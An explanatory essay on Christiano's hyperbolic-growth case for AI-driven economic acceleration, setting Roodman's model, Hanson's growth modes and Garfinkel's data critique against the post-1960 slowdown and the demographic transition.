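# Christiano's hyperbolic-growth argument for AI acceleration and the post-1960 slowdown objection

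## Hyperbolic growth and Christiano's argument

The world economy grows by about 3% a year. The hyperbolic-growth argument is a reason to take seriously the possibility that this rate will rise a great deal. For most of history the economy grew far more slowly than it does now, and growth seems to have sped up as the economy got bigger. If that pattern still partly holds, growth could speed up again, most likely because of artificial intelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for early work on training AI systems from human feedback, made the argument in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), a 2017 blog post titled "Hyperbolic growth", and an online debate in 2020. One objection from his critics is that growth stopped speeding up around 1960.

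In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson examined whether AI could bring growth of about ten times the present rate. An increase from 3% to 30% a year would shorten the economy's doubling time from 23 years to less than three.

### The equation

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Its growth rate is the percentage it gains in a year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. Under exponential growth the percentage stays the same, so the doubling time does too, however large the economy has become. Under superexponential growth the percentage itself rises and the doublings come faster and faster. Hyperbolic growth is the kind of superexponential growth in which the rate rises as a power of the economy's size.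 The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, builds his model of economic history around this relationship:

g = s·y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If B is 0.5, the economy must quadruple for its growth rate to double.

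Any B above zero has a strange consequence, and a little calculus brings it out. An economy of size y growing at rate g adds g·y each year, so dy/dt = g·y. Differentiating the equation for g then gives:

dg/dt = s·B·y^(B−1)·dy/dt = B·g·(s·y^B) = B·g²

This is easier to understand in terms of 1/g, the number of years the economy would take to double if it kept adding the same absolute amount each year. At 3% growth, that is 33 years. The rate of change of 1/g is −(dg/dt)/g², which equals −B. So 1/g falls by B each year and reaches zero after 1/(B·g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. At that point, growth is infinite. Starting from 3% growth, this takes 33 years if B is 1 and 67 years if B is 0.5.

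For example, suppose B = 1 and an economy's next doubling will take 1,000 years. It will then grow twice as fast, so the following doubling will take 500 years, and the ones after that 250 and 125. The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … converges to 2,000, so the economy in the formula doubles infinitely many times and becomes infinite 2,000 years after the start. With a smaller B, doubling times shrink more slowly. At B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the whole series adds up to roughly three and a half times the first doubling time.

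### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and cybernetician, published the best-known forecast of this kind in *Science* in 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They began by noting that exponential growth leaves out interactions between people. If two populations each grow at 2% a year, so does their total, whether or not they interact. But people compete for land and food, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. When these interactions matter, the size of the population should affect its growth rate.

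Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population over some 2,000 years and found a scale exponent of about 1. With that exponent, population is inversely proportional to the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity, so it doubles each time the years left halve. They calculated that the curve would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In 1960, with 66 years left, the world held about 3 billion people. The same rule gives 1.5 billion in 1894 and 750 million in 1762, both close to the usual estimates.

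The world's actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay based on a conversation with Christiano, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) writes that the precise day was mostly a joke. Population fell below the curve almost as soon as the paper appeared, because people in richer societies began to have fewer children than they could support.

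Even without that change, the curve had to fail before its final date. On a curve with B = 1, each doubling takes half the time that remains, so two years before the end the human population would have to double in a single year, which biology rules out. Biology limits output less tightly, but output needs energy and materials, which are finite. Near the infinity, a formula like this no longer describes its subject. It can't be used to work out what will happen there, or how long before the infinity it will start to go wrong.

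Roodman's own curve for GWP also reaches infinity this century. He does not expect output to become infinite, but he thinks it may still increase enormously, or that the system may collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language account of the same work, describes any system whose growth rate rises with its size as "inherently unstable".

The argument about AI hardly depends on growth reaching infinity. For growth to go from 3% to 30%, the relationship between the economy's size and its growth rate has to hold while the growth rate rises another tenfold. That is still a large extrapolation, to an economy ten times larger than today's if B is 1, or a hundred times larger if B is 0.5.

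### The ideas feedback loop

A curve that fits the past is a poor guide to the future unless something explains the fit. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas raise output. The economist Michael Kremer formalized this loop in 1993, drawing on older work about population and invention.

Alexander illustrates the loop with an island whose coconuts can feed 100 people. The population can't stay above 100, because any extra people starve. Then someone finds a better way to farm coconuts, the island can feed 200, and the population soon doubles. Each person is about as poor as before, but there are now twice as many people who might have the next idea.

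The story leads to the equation under two assumptions. The first is that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea and each idea raises productivity by the same percentage, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population expands until income per person is back at subsistence, which ties population growth to technological growth. Together, they make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the equation with B = 1. Because income per person stays constant, total output grows at the same rate as population.

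Ideas matter here because they can be shared. Once someone has invented the plough, other farmers can make their own without reinventing it. Doubling an economy's land, tools and workers should roughly double its output, and if its ideas also improve, output more than doubles.

The first assumption is optimistic, since later ideas may be harder to find than early ones, but the feedback loop can still work if they are somewhat harder. Ben Garfinkel's sceptical review of the evidence, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), considers a version of Kremer's model in which existing technology doesn't help people find more. Growth is still hyperbolic in that version, with a growth rate proportional to population to the power of two thirds. The second assumption is more fragile, because if extra output stops leading to extra people, the loop breaks and nothing else in the model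 restores it.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Laid out in steps, Christiano's argument runs as follows.

1. Over the long run, economic growth has sped up as the economy has grown.
2. The slowdown of recent decades is only weak evidence that this is over.
3. AI could supply what has gone missing, by letting extra output produce extra thinking and labour without waiting for extra people.

So renewed acceleration deserves serious weight in anyone's picture of the future.

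Christiano's 2014 essay supports the first premise with three doubling times: more than 1,500 years around ten thousand years ago, about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 years in the twentieth. He also plots a GWP series by the economist Bradford DeLong, in which the doubling time starts at 8,000 years and levels off at around 25, a speed-up of about 300 times. On average, the growth rate doubled each time the economy doubled one and a half times, which implies a scale exponent of about two thirds. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates a range of 0.5 to 0.75. This gives Christiano's figure only limited support, because AI Impacts also used DeLong's series, whose early figures are crude estimates.

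The second premise responds to the objection that technology already helps people invent more technology, so the acceleration should be visible now. Christiano called this a "weak objection" in 2014. He replied that growth had been accelerating for a very long time, except during a historically brief stretch of 50 to 75 years, and that there had been comparable lulls before. AI Impacts describes the same stretch as a period in which the acceleration reversed. By 2020 Christiano gave the objection more weight. He listed the modern stagnation among the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, and said that decades of stagnation should raise the probability of further stagnation.

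He describes two routes for the third premise. In one, machines take over research, so better technology yields more and cheaper researchers, who improve the technology further. In the other, technology stands still but machines replace human labour in general. The economy can then grow as fast as robots can build more robots, rather than at the pace of human reproduction, until resources run short. Alexander's essay connects the first route to the feedback loop. Industrial machinery multiplied the work one person could do, he writes, but "tractors can't invent things". Money used to buy food, which supported more people, some of whom made discoveries. With AI, money could buy the researchers directly.

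Christiano accepts that returns to intellectual effort must diminish eventually, but he expects this to matter only far beyond the human level. He calls that "a pretty solid prediction". Much depends on it, but the essay contains no argument for it.

### How strong the claim is

In 2014, Christiano forecast that growth will probably rise by at least a factor of ten. Most of his confidence comes from the third premise, which concerns how machines able to do human work would affect an economy. He says that extending the historical trend gives no particularly robust or even meaningful predictions, and the one lesson he draws from it is that a future with much faster growth should not surprise anybody. The idea may seem weird to someone who grew up in the later twentieth century, and he thinks that reaction is reasonable as an intuition but inconsistent with the historical record.

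Christiano put it even more modestly in 2020, writing in comments under Garfinkel's review that historical extrapolation leaves him at "maybe, maybe not". He still counts this as a "super important update", because many people start from a strong presumption that the future will be like the recent past, and he might otherwise have shared it. Without that presumption, he cannot dismiss the possibility of a transformed century just because most centuries are not transformed, and he has to look at what is happening in technology.

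In the same exchange he quoted a short earlier post of his, which says that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". That sounds firmer than "maybe, maybe not", and he conceded that the post was imprecise. He explained that continued acceleration is his modal guess, the most likely of many outcomes, but that any specific version of it is still fairly unlikely.

The 2020 comments also contain a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a curve. In this version, accelerations happen more or less at random, but on a timescale set by the current growth rate. The historical base rate is then a significant chance of acceleration during each doubling of output. Christiano doesn't put a number on this chance, but suppose for illustration that it is one in three. When output took 1,000 years to double, there was a one-in-three chance of acceleration every 1,000 years. At today's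 pace, there is the same chance every 23 years, and a 70% chance of at least one acceleration within three doublings, or about 70 years.

Christiano's argument depends almost entirely on measuring time in doublings of the economy rather than in years. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are two accelerations in about twelve thousand years, so measuring in years puts the chance of another in the next century below 2%. Measuring in doublings is reasonable if growth comes from accumulating ideas and output, because a century in which the economy doubles four times produces far more of both than a century with almost no growth.

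The choice has a drawback, though, which one participant in the exchange came close to identifying. A stretch without acceleration counts for more when it falls late in history, because it contains more doublings. Fifty to 75 years is a short part of the time since farming began, but it covers two or three doublings of the world economy. If each doubling had a one in three chance of bringing acceleration, three in a row without it would happen about 30% of the time. Such a run is not very surprising, but it should lower the estimate somewhat.

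Christiano thinks further acceleration is an equally good bet if growth rose in a few separate revolutions rather than along one smooth curve. But the base-rate version of the argument still needs accelerations to have been reasonably frequent when counted in doublings, and the evidence on this from before the last few centuries consists of rough population estimates.

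## Whether the long record shows one accelerating trend

The fullest attempt to fit a single trend to economic history is Roodman's 2020 model. His data begin in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. That is four million people multiplied by $400, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for a year of bare subsistence. GWP reaches $78 billion in the year 1, $397 billion in 1700 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so the ancient figures are little more than population estimates converted into dollars.

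### One trend with random shocks

History doesn't follow a smooth curve, so Roodman adds random shocks to the equation that links growth to size. The effects of these shocks carry forward. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, since smaller economies grow more slowly in the model, and an invention that arrives early speeds up everything after it. Ordinary regression treats each departure from the curve as having no later effects, which understates how much history could have varied. When Roodman simulated twenty alternative histories for Open Philanthropy, all starting in 10,000 BCE, one economy took off by 3000 BCE and others had still not done so by 5000 CE.

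He estimates the scale exponent B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time GWP grows about 3.5-fold, because 2^(1/0.55) is about 3.5. Raising growth from 3% to 30% would require an economy about 66 times the size of today's.

In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median date for output to reach infinity is 2047. The uncertainty in that median is 16 years either way, and the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 10^-69. Both figures assume that the model is right, and the chance that its equation is wrong is vastly greater than 10^-69. At the actual growth rate of 3% and a B of 0.55, output would reach infinity in 60 years. Roodman's fitted curve takes about half that time because it has an economy of 2019's size growing at roughly 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate.

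Roodman doesn't offer 2047 as a prediction. He takes the infinity as a sign of instability, which one of his simulations illustrates. In it, he added a slowly renewing stock of natural resources that production uses up. The feedback from size to growth still made output take off, but output then exhausted the resources and fell almost to zero.

He also tested the effect of errors in the early data by raising all the figures together and then lowering them, by a factor of 2.7 for the oldest and by much less for recent ones. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a bias running through the whole series would matter little, but it doesn't test for a mistake in one crucial figure. His choice of modern data made more difference. With annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, B fell to 0.43 and the median date moved to 2073.

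### The industrial revolution as a test

Because the model specifies how far output should stray from the trend, Roodman could test it against actual output. He fitted it to the data through 1700 and simulated 10,000 paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He then repeated the test for later dates, adding the earlier observations to the fit each time. Output in 1870 and 1913 was still above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, three given observations in a row would all be above the 90th percentile about one time in a thousand.

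In his series, GWP grew by about 0.19% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 2.1% a year between 1870 and 1913, which is eleven times faster. The economy was about five times larger in the later period, which at a B of 0.55 should have made growth only about two and a half times faster. Roodman concluded for Open Philanthropy that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past and was more than noise around one trend.

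Departures from the trend are easy to miss on his chart of the whole period, where the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples on a straight line. Both axes are logarithmic, with time measured in years before 2047, so a departure that doubles world output is barely visible.

Roodman's statistics reject constant exponential growth over the whole 12,000 years. The more serious alternative is that growth was slow for most of history and then went through a transition to fast growth. A fit to the full record can't rule this out, as Garfinkel shows with an example in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* If the world had no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards, size would have no effect on growth within either period, yet a regression on the whole series would find an exponent clearly above zero. Such a result shows that growth is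 faster now than it used to be, which nobody in the debate disputes. Only the record from before the industrial revolution can show whether growth was already accelerating.

### How good the ancient figures are

Garfinkel considers most of that record close to guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman's ancient figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Writing for Open Philanthropy, Roodman quotes their admission: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

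What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets for population alone. Roodman points out that such datasets are not independent, because authors have copied, adjusted and extended one another's numbers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Garfinkel took the population figures up to 1700 at face value and estimated an exponent between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. The result is fragile. When he gave more weight to observations covering longer intervals, the exponent was above zero for most of the period. Most of that effect came from one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, the exponent was again indistinguishable from zero until about the industrial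 revolution.

Roodman replied in the comments under Garfinkel's review that the important question is whether B exceeds zero, and that much of the review tests whether it equals 1. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His own regression doesn't settle whether B exceeds zero, because its range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes both zero, which would mean exponential growth, and values only slightly below Roodman's exponent.

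Christiano thought a regression on growth rates was the wrong tool for data this noisy, and preferred to compare average growth over the longest available spans. Output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. Had it grown at the same rate for the 10,000 years before that, it would have risen by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. Dividing the year 1 population of about 170 million by that factor gives about 13,000 people at the start of farming, far below the usual estimate of four million. So growth before the year 1 must have been slower than growth after it.

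The argument relies heavily on the estimate for the year 1, as Christiano conceded. If output only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over the previous 10,000 years, which is believable. He thought that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the year-1 population could remove the apparent acceleration, and that the real error could easily be larger. He therefore concluded that the case for continuous acceleration had one fewer data point.

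That figure is also suspect because it rests partly on an assumption about the shape of history, which is what it is being used to test. McEvedy and Jones put the population in the year 1 about 100 million below that in the year 1000. They defended the low number partly by saying that it better fitted the rising curve they believed population had followed.

The effect is large. On their figures, population grew by about 0.037% a year in the 10,000 years before the year 1 and by about 0.064% a year in the fifteen centuries after it. If the world instead already had 265 million people in the year 1, as many as in the year 1000, the two rates would be 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth would have slowed.

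Archaeology provides evidence independent of the atlas. Researchers radiocarbon-date charcoal, bones and other remains from a region, and use the number from each period as a rough measure of its population. Many of the resulting curves show a burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to the arrival of intensive farming, followed by a flat stretch or a decline. This pattern looks more like a series of steps than a steady acceleration.

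Christiano wasn't persuaded, because the bursts come at different times in different places and his own simulations of continuous but noisy growth produced similar curves. He also doubted that the method can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data don't help settle the question. Neither kind of evidence comes close to showing that growth accelerated between the spread of farming and about 1500.

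### Growth modes

The main alternative to a single accelerating trend is a few separate eras. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted two million years of world output with a few growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows faster than the rest, and eventually becomes large enough to determine the overall growth rate.

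Hanson's preferred version has three modes. Output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. It would double every 6.3 years under industry once the transition was complete. The version's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve.

That comparison favors Hanson's growth-mode model, which has eight adjustable parameters to Roodman's four. A model with more parameters should fit better whether or not it is true. Christiano made this objection to the three-era picture in general. He added that the picture fits the period after 1500 terribly, because growth rose over several centuries rather than in one jump.

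Hanson's own results show the difficulty. When he modeled growth as a simple sum of exponential modes, he needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years. He found this mode hard to interpret, and it seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. His preferred version replaces it with a parameter for how gradual each transition is. In that version, the industrial transition is so slow that industry doesn't overtake the older mode until 2020.

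Garfinkel favours a looser idea than clean exponentials, in which the industrial revolution removed some barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop. He sees no reason why a transition lasting a few centuries should follow a tidy formula. The figures for 1500 to 1800 are also still uncertain. Potatoes and maize from the Americas raised population in that period, but their arrival was arguably a one-off event and so is weak evidence about the underlying trend.

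Garfinkel's positive case comes mostly from economic history. If larger populations produce more ideas and hence faster growth, it is odd that the industrial revolution began in Britain rather than China. China had something like 30 times as many people and comparable technology, yet historians generally find little technological progress there at the time. The eras also differed in their sources of energy. Before fossil fuels, people got nearly all their power from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how much one person could produce. He cites the historian Robert Allen's explanation that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines in Britain and hardly anywhere else.

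Christiano answered that a few centuries is a small gap in a process this noisy. On a scale of ten thousand years, 1200 and 1700 are almost the same date, and he would have bet on China innovating and growing rapidly again within 500 years or so. He also thought that a long list of causes counts against a sudden break, because it would then be necessary to explain why they all changed together. Garfinkel replied that they did change within a few centuries of one another, perhaps because one set off the next, though he admitted that something about this remains mysterious.

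With so little reliable data, much of the disagreement is about starting assumptions. Christiano gives more weight to the simplicity of a single process, and Garfinkel to the qualitative differences between a farming society and an industrial one. Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, but after his own model failed on the nineteenth century, he conceded that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

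Later work on productivity gives the episodic view some support. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that the amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those dates the percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises, which would be an exponent of −1 in Roodman's equation. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity rises by constant amounts.

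If this is right, productivity growth has sped up in bursts and slowed in between. That doesn't settle whether GWP has followed one accelerating trend, because GWP also grows with the number of workers and machines. Three bursts in three centuries also fit poorly with a single industrial transition.

### Whether growth modes allow another jump

Abandoning the single trend weakens Christiano's conclusion only partly, because if growth has jumped before, it could jump again. Hanson suggests that jumps may happen because some ways of growing are impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In that case, size would still drive acceleration, but by taking the economy past such thresholds.

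Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next does the same, the world economy will double every week or two, and he thought this could begin within a century. This doubling time deserves little confidence because it is based on three past jumps in speed, the first of which depends on treating the evolution of larger animal brains as an even earlier mode. His other version, which fits the data almost as well, gives a next doubling time of anything from under three weeks to four years. The predicted start date is no more reliable. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, his preferred version would have put the next jump in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

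In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky accepts that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern. He still thinks a future growth explosion is plausible whether the past shows one accelerating trend or a series of growth modes, though the case is somewhat weaker if it has to rely on growth modes. Garfinkel, who doubts the long trend, also thinks another jump in growth is likely. Based only on the fact that growth has jumped twice, he puts the chance of at least one more jump, at some unspecified time, above 50%.

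Hanson's figures also give an estimate of the chance of acceleration in each doubling of output, which Christiano's base-rate argument lacks. Hunting lasted for about nine doublings and farming for about eight. One jump every eight doublings is a chance of one in eight per doubling, or about 33% over the next three doublings, which would take roughly 70 years. An average of two cases could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so the chance over three doublings might be as low as 18% or as high as 58%.

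## The slowdown since 1960 and the demographic transition

Economic growth has slowed since 1960, the best-measured period in the record. Christiano's second premise is that this slowdown is only weak evidence that the long acceleration has ended. How weak the evidence is depends on the slowdown's size and cause.

### Growth since 1960

The world population growth rate peaked in the 1960s. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, gives a peak of 2.1% a year in 1968. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, uses newer UN estimates, which put the peak in 1963. The rate has since more than halved, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 0.83% for 2026.

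Population growth will probably keep falling. The UN (2024) expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author at Northwestern University expect a much earlier peak, of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

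GWP growth also peaked around the 1960s. It averaged a little over 5% a year in that decade and about 3% in the 2010s. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The World Bank's figures for the same years are 2.9% and 2.5%, according to Xinhua's *World Bank lowers 2026 global growth forecast to 2.5 pct* (2026). Its figures are lower mainly because it converts currencies at market exchange rates, while the IMF adjusts for local prices, which gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing countries. War in the Middle East and expensive oil have depressed growth in 2026, so that year's figure alone is weak evidence of a long-run trend. But the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025) had already forecast average growth of just 2.5% in the 2020s, the slowest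 of any decade since the 1960s.

Frontier economies, which already use the best available technology and so can't grow by catching up, stopped accelerating long before 1960. Their income per person has grown at a near-constant rate of roughly 2% a year for more than a century. World growth kept rising until the 1960s partly because other countries were catching up with them.

Mismeasurement could be hiding an acceleration. Statisticians have no good way to price a product that didn't exist before, such as the first smartphone, so they may understate recent growth. Davidson doubts that correcting for this could make recent growth fit Roodman's curve. Growth figures for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same problem, so correcting all of them might not raise recent growth relative to earlier growth. He also has the impression that people value free services such as email and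 social media too little to change the totals much.

### The slowdown measured in doublings

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, who is sceptical of a future growth explosion, measures the slowdown in doublings of the economy, as Christiano does for earlier history. By his count, the world economy has doubled about three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from around 6% to around 3%. He argues that this fall is unprecedented, because the growth rate had always clearly risen over three doublings before.

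His count of doublings is about right. DeLong's output figure for 1955 and Roodman's for 2019, both in 1990 dollars, are 3.8 doublings apart, and most of one doubling happened in the decade to 1965. Measured by averages for whole decades rather than the rate around 1965, growth fell from just over 5% to about 3%, a drop of roughly two fifths, which is a little smaller than he says.

The slowdown is "unprecedented", but there are few earlier periods to compare it with. In Roodman's series, output doubled between 15 and 16 times from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Excluding the last three doublings, the series contains only four separate stretches of three doublings, and two of those fall entirely before 1700, where the figures are mostly guesswork. Vinding himself considers the pattern only weak evidence that the era of rising growth is over.

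The slowdown also started from unusually fast growth in the 1960s. On Roodman's fitted curve, where B is 0.55 and growth is 7% at 2019's output, an economy one eighth as large should grow at 7%/8^0.55, or about 2.2%. The world economy of the 1960s grew more than twice as fast, so some slowdown would have been a return to the trend. But growth is now less than half of what the curve implies, which a return to the trend can't explain. When Roodman tested his model against each period, all four observations since 1990 were lower than it predicted.

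The slowdown is strong evidence against a smooth growth curve that still holds today, but very little evidence against another jump. If the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, the three doublings since 1960 should have roughly tripled it, but it fell. If growth instead jumps occasionally, with a one-in-eight chance per doubling as Hanson's figures suggest, three doublings would pass without a jump about two thirds of the time.

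Philippon's work on productivity strengthens the objection because it suggests that growth normally slows. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it rises by about 0.025 each year. That increase was 2.5% growth at the start, 1.25% forty years later, when productivity had doubled, and about 1% after sixty years.

Philippon tested this by fitting a constant-amount model and a constant-percentage model to American data for 1947 to 1983 and using each to forecast the years up to 2019. The constant-percentage model forecast far too much growth, while the constant-amount model came close. The constant-amount model also forecast better in each of 23 countries with data from 1890. On this evidence, there is no productivity slowdown to explain, and no reason to expect the decline in percentage growth to end by itself. Percentage growth would keep drifting towards zero unless the amount added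 each year rose, as Philippon finds it did around 1930.

### How the feedback loop broke

The most popular explanation for why growth stopped accelerating, among people who take the long trend seriously, is the demographic transition, in which societies have fewer children as they get richer. Alexander's 2019 essay gives the clearest version.

The ideas feedback loop could speed up growth only while population kept pace with output. Even with plenty of food, few countries have sustained natural population growth much above 3 or 4% a year. Once output grows faster than population can, people get richer.

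Then people began to choose smaller families. Parents who could afford eight children had two or three, and spent the money on the children's education and on comfort. Output kept rising, but people no longer used the extra output to raise more children, so the number of potential inventors stopped growing faster and faster.

The timing of the slowdown fits the demographic transition reasonably well. In Alexander's account, Britain left its accelerating path between about 1850 and 1900, as its demographic transition took hold, and the world left its own around 1960. One reader objected that his chart exaggerates the break because it plots doubling times against the number of years before 2020, an arbitrary date. Moving the date to 2050 or 2100 brings the recent points much closer to the old line. But the break also appears in a similar chart Christiano had made, which avoids this problem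 by plotting doubling times against the size of the economy.

The account is less convincing about when incomes first began to rise. Alexander puts this in England around 1650 and reports Christiano's theory that technology had begun to outrun the fastest possible population growth. But he also says Britain's population didn't grow between 1660 and 1700, which he blames on repeated plagues, so population growth can't have been anywhere near its biological limit. The limit matters much more by the 1960s, when output was growing at over 5% a year. Population could not have kept up even if every family had wanted as many children as it could feed.

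Slower population growth directly accounts for more than half of the fall in GWP growth. GWP growth is roughly population growth plus growth in income per person. Population growth has fallen by about 1.3 percentage points since its peak, and GWP growth by a little over two. This would hold even if population had no effect on ideas. It supports the demographic account of the slowdown, but it doesn't show whether a shortage of inventors is holding back technology.

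If the demographic account is right, it undermines one of Christiano's replies and helps another. He compared the slowdown with earlier lulls, and Roodman likewise wonders whether it is only a "century-scale pause". During earlier lulls, however, more output still led to more people, so growth could pick up again by itself. That is no longer true, so waiting is not enough. But a slowdown with a known cause is poor evidence that growth can never accelerate again. On this account, acceleration requires something that can have ideas and whose numbers can be increased by spending money, and Christiano thinks AI could meet both conditions. Higher birth rates alone would not be enough, because the population can't grow fast enough.

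### Growth when ideas get harder to find

A common objection to this account is that frontier economies grow no faster than they did in 1880, even though the world's population is several times larger. If more people meant more ideas and more ideas meant faster growth, these economies should be growing faster now.

The answer comes from the semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find as technology improves. It builds on work by the economist Charles Jones, who pointed out in 1995 that research effort had risen a great deal without any rise in productivity growth. In the model,

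growth rate of technology = c·R^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. λ is the return to adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate one another's work it is lower. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

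steady growth rate of technology = λn/β

Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. Technology then grows by 4%/3, or about 1.3% a year. After a century there are fifty times as many researchers, but technology is still growing at 1.3% a year, because each time technology doubles, it takes 2^3 = 8 times as many researchers to maintain the same percentage growth.

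The larger population since 1880 did not have to bring faster growth, because the extra researchers were needed just to keep growth where it was. In this model, the steady rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. That number has grown roughly exponentially, which would give roughly exponential growth in technology.

The model also predicts a future slowdown. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while the share of people in research rises, and that share can't rise forever. If the number of researchers grew only as fast as the world's population does now, at 0.83% a year, technology would eventually grow by less than 0.3% a year. Once population stopped growing, technological growth would fade towards zero. Philippon's model also predicts a slowdown, but in it percentage growth falls even while the supply of researchers keeps growing.

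Growth can accelerate again if better technology leads to more researchers, so that n rises instead of staying fixed. But each improvement has to bring in more than enough researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. If β is 3, each doubling of technology must increase the number of researchers more than eightfold.

Past societies would have struggled to meet this condition. Suppose a farming economy has a fixed amount of land, and 1% more workers produce two thirds of a percent more food. Doubling its technology lets it feed exactly eight times as many people, which is enough for steady growth but not for acceleration. If the feedback loop drove the long acceleration, then either ideas got harder to find more slowly than a β of 3 implies, or a growing share of people were inventing things.

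### What the starting growth rate does to the forecast

Roodman's forecasts leave out the demographic transition. In his main model, growth rises with output regardless of population. He justifies this model with a fuller one in which extra output produces extra people. The fuller model can also generate accelerating growth with a fixed population, but only with extreme parameter values that are hard to reconcile with the past century.

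Davidson focused much of his early work for his 2021 report on Roodman's model and came to trust it less. The model's 7% growth rate for 2020 is based on the size of the economy, without separately accounting for recent growth. World growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous two decades, and frontier economies were growing at about 2%.

The time until growth reaches 30% depends heavily on the starting growth rate. In a hyperbolic model, 1/g falls by B each year, where g is the growth rate. At 7% growth, 1/g is 14.3, and at 30% it is 3.3. With B at 0.55, the fall takes (14.3 − 3.3)/0.55 years, or about 20. If growth starts at 2%, 1/g has to fall from 50 to 3.3, which takes about 85 years.

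Davidson made a similar adjustment to Roodman's full model, with its random shocks, and his dates come out close to this simple calculation.

| Growth rate in 2020 | Years until 30% growth | Date by this calculation | Davidson's median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 85 | 2105 | about 2110 or later |

The delay is so long because the early doublings of the growth rate take the longest. Going from 2% to 4% takes 45 years, going from 4% to 8% takes another 23, and going from 16% to 30% takes only about five. Roodman's model starts at 7%, which is halfway between 2% and 24% in terms of doublings, so it skips the much slower first half. Using the IMF's 3.1% for 2026 as the starting rate gives a wait of 53 years, until about 2079.

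Davidson gives his adjusted versions more weight than the original as extrapolations of past growth, but he doesn't claim that they are better models. They overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. They move the date by three to seven decades without changing the historical trend.

Even the adjusted dates depend on the assumption that extra output still produces extra inventors. Davidson thinks it stopped doing so in the late nineteenth century and that advanced AI could make it do so again. If he is right, the curve describes how growth might behave after AI arrives but can't be used to predict when it will arrive.

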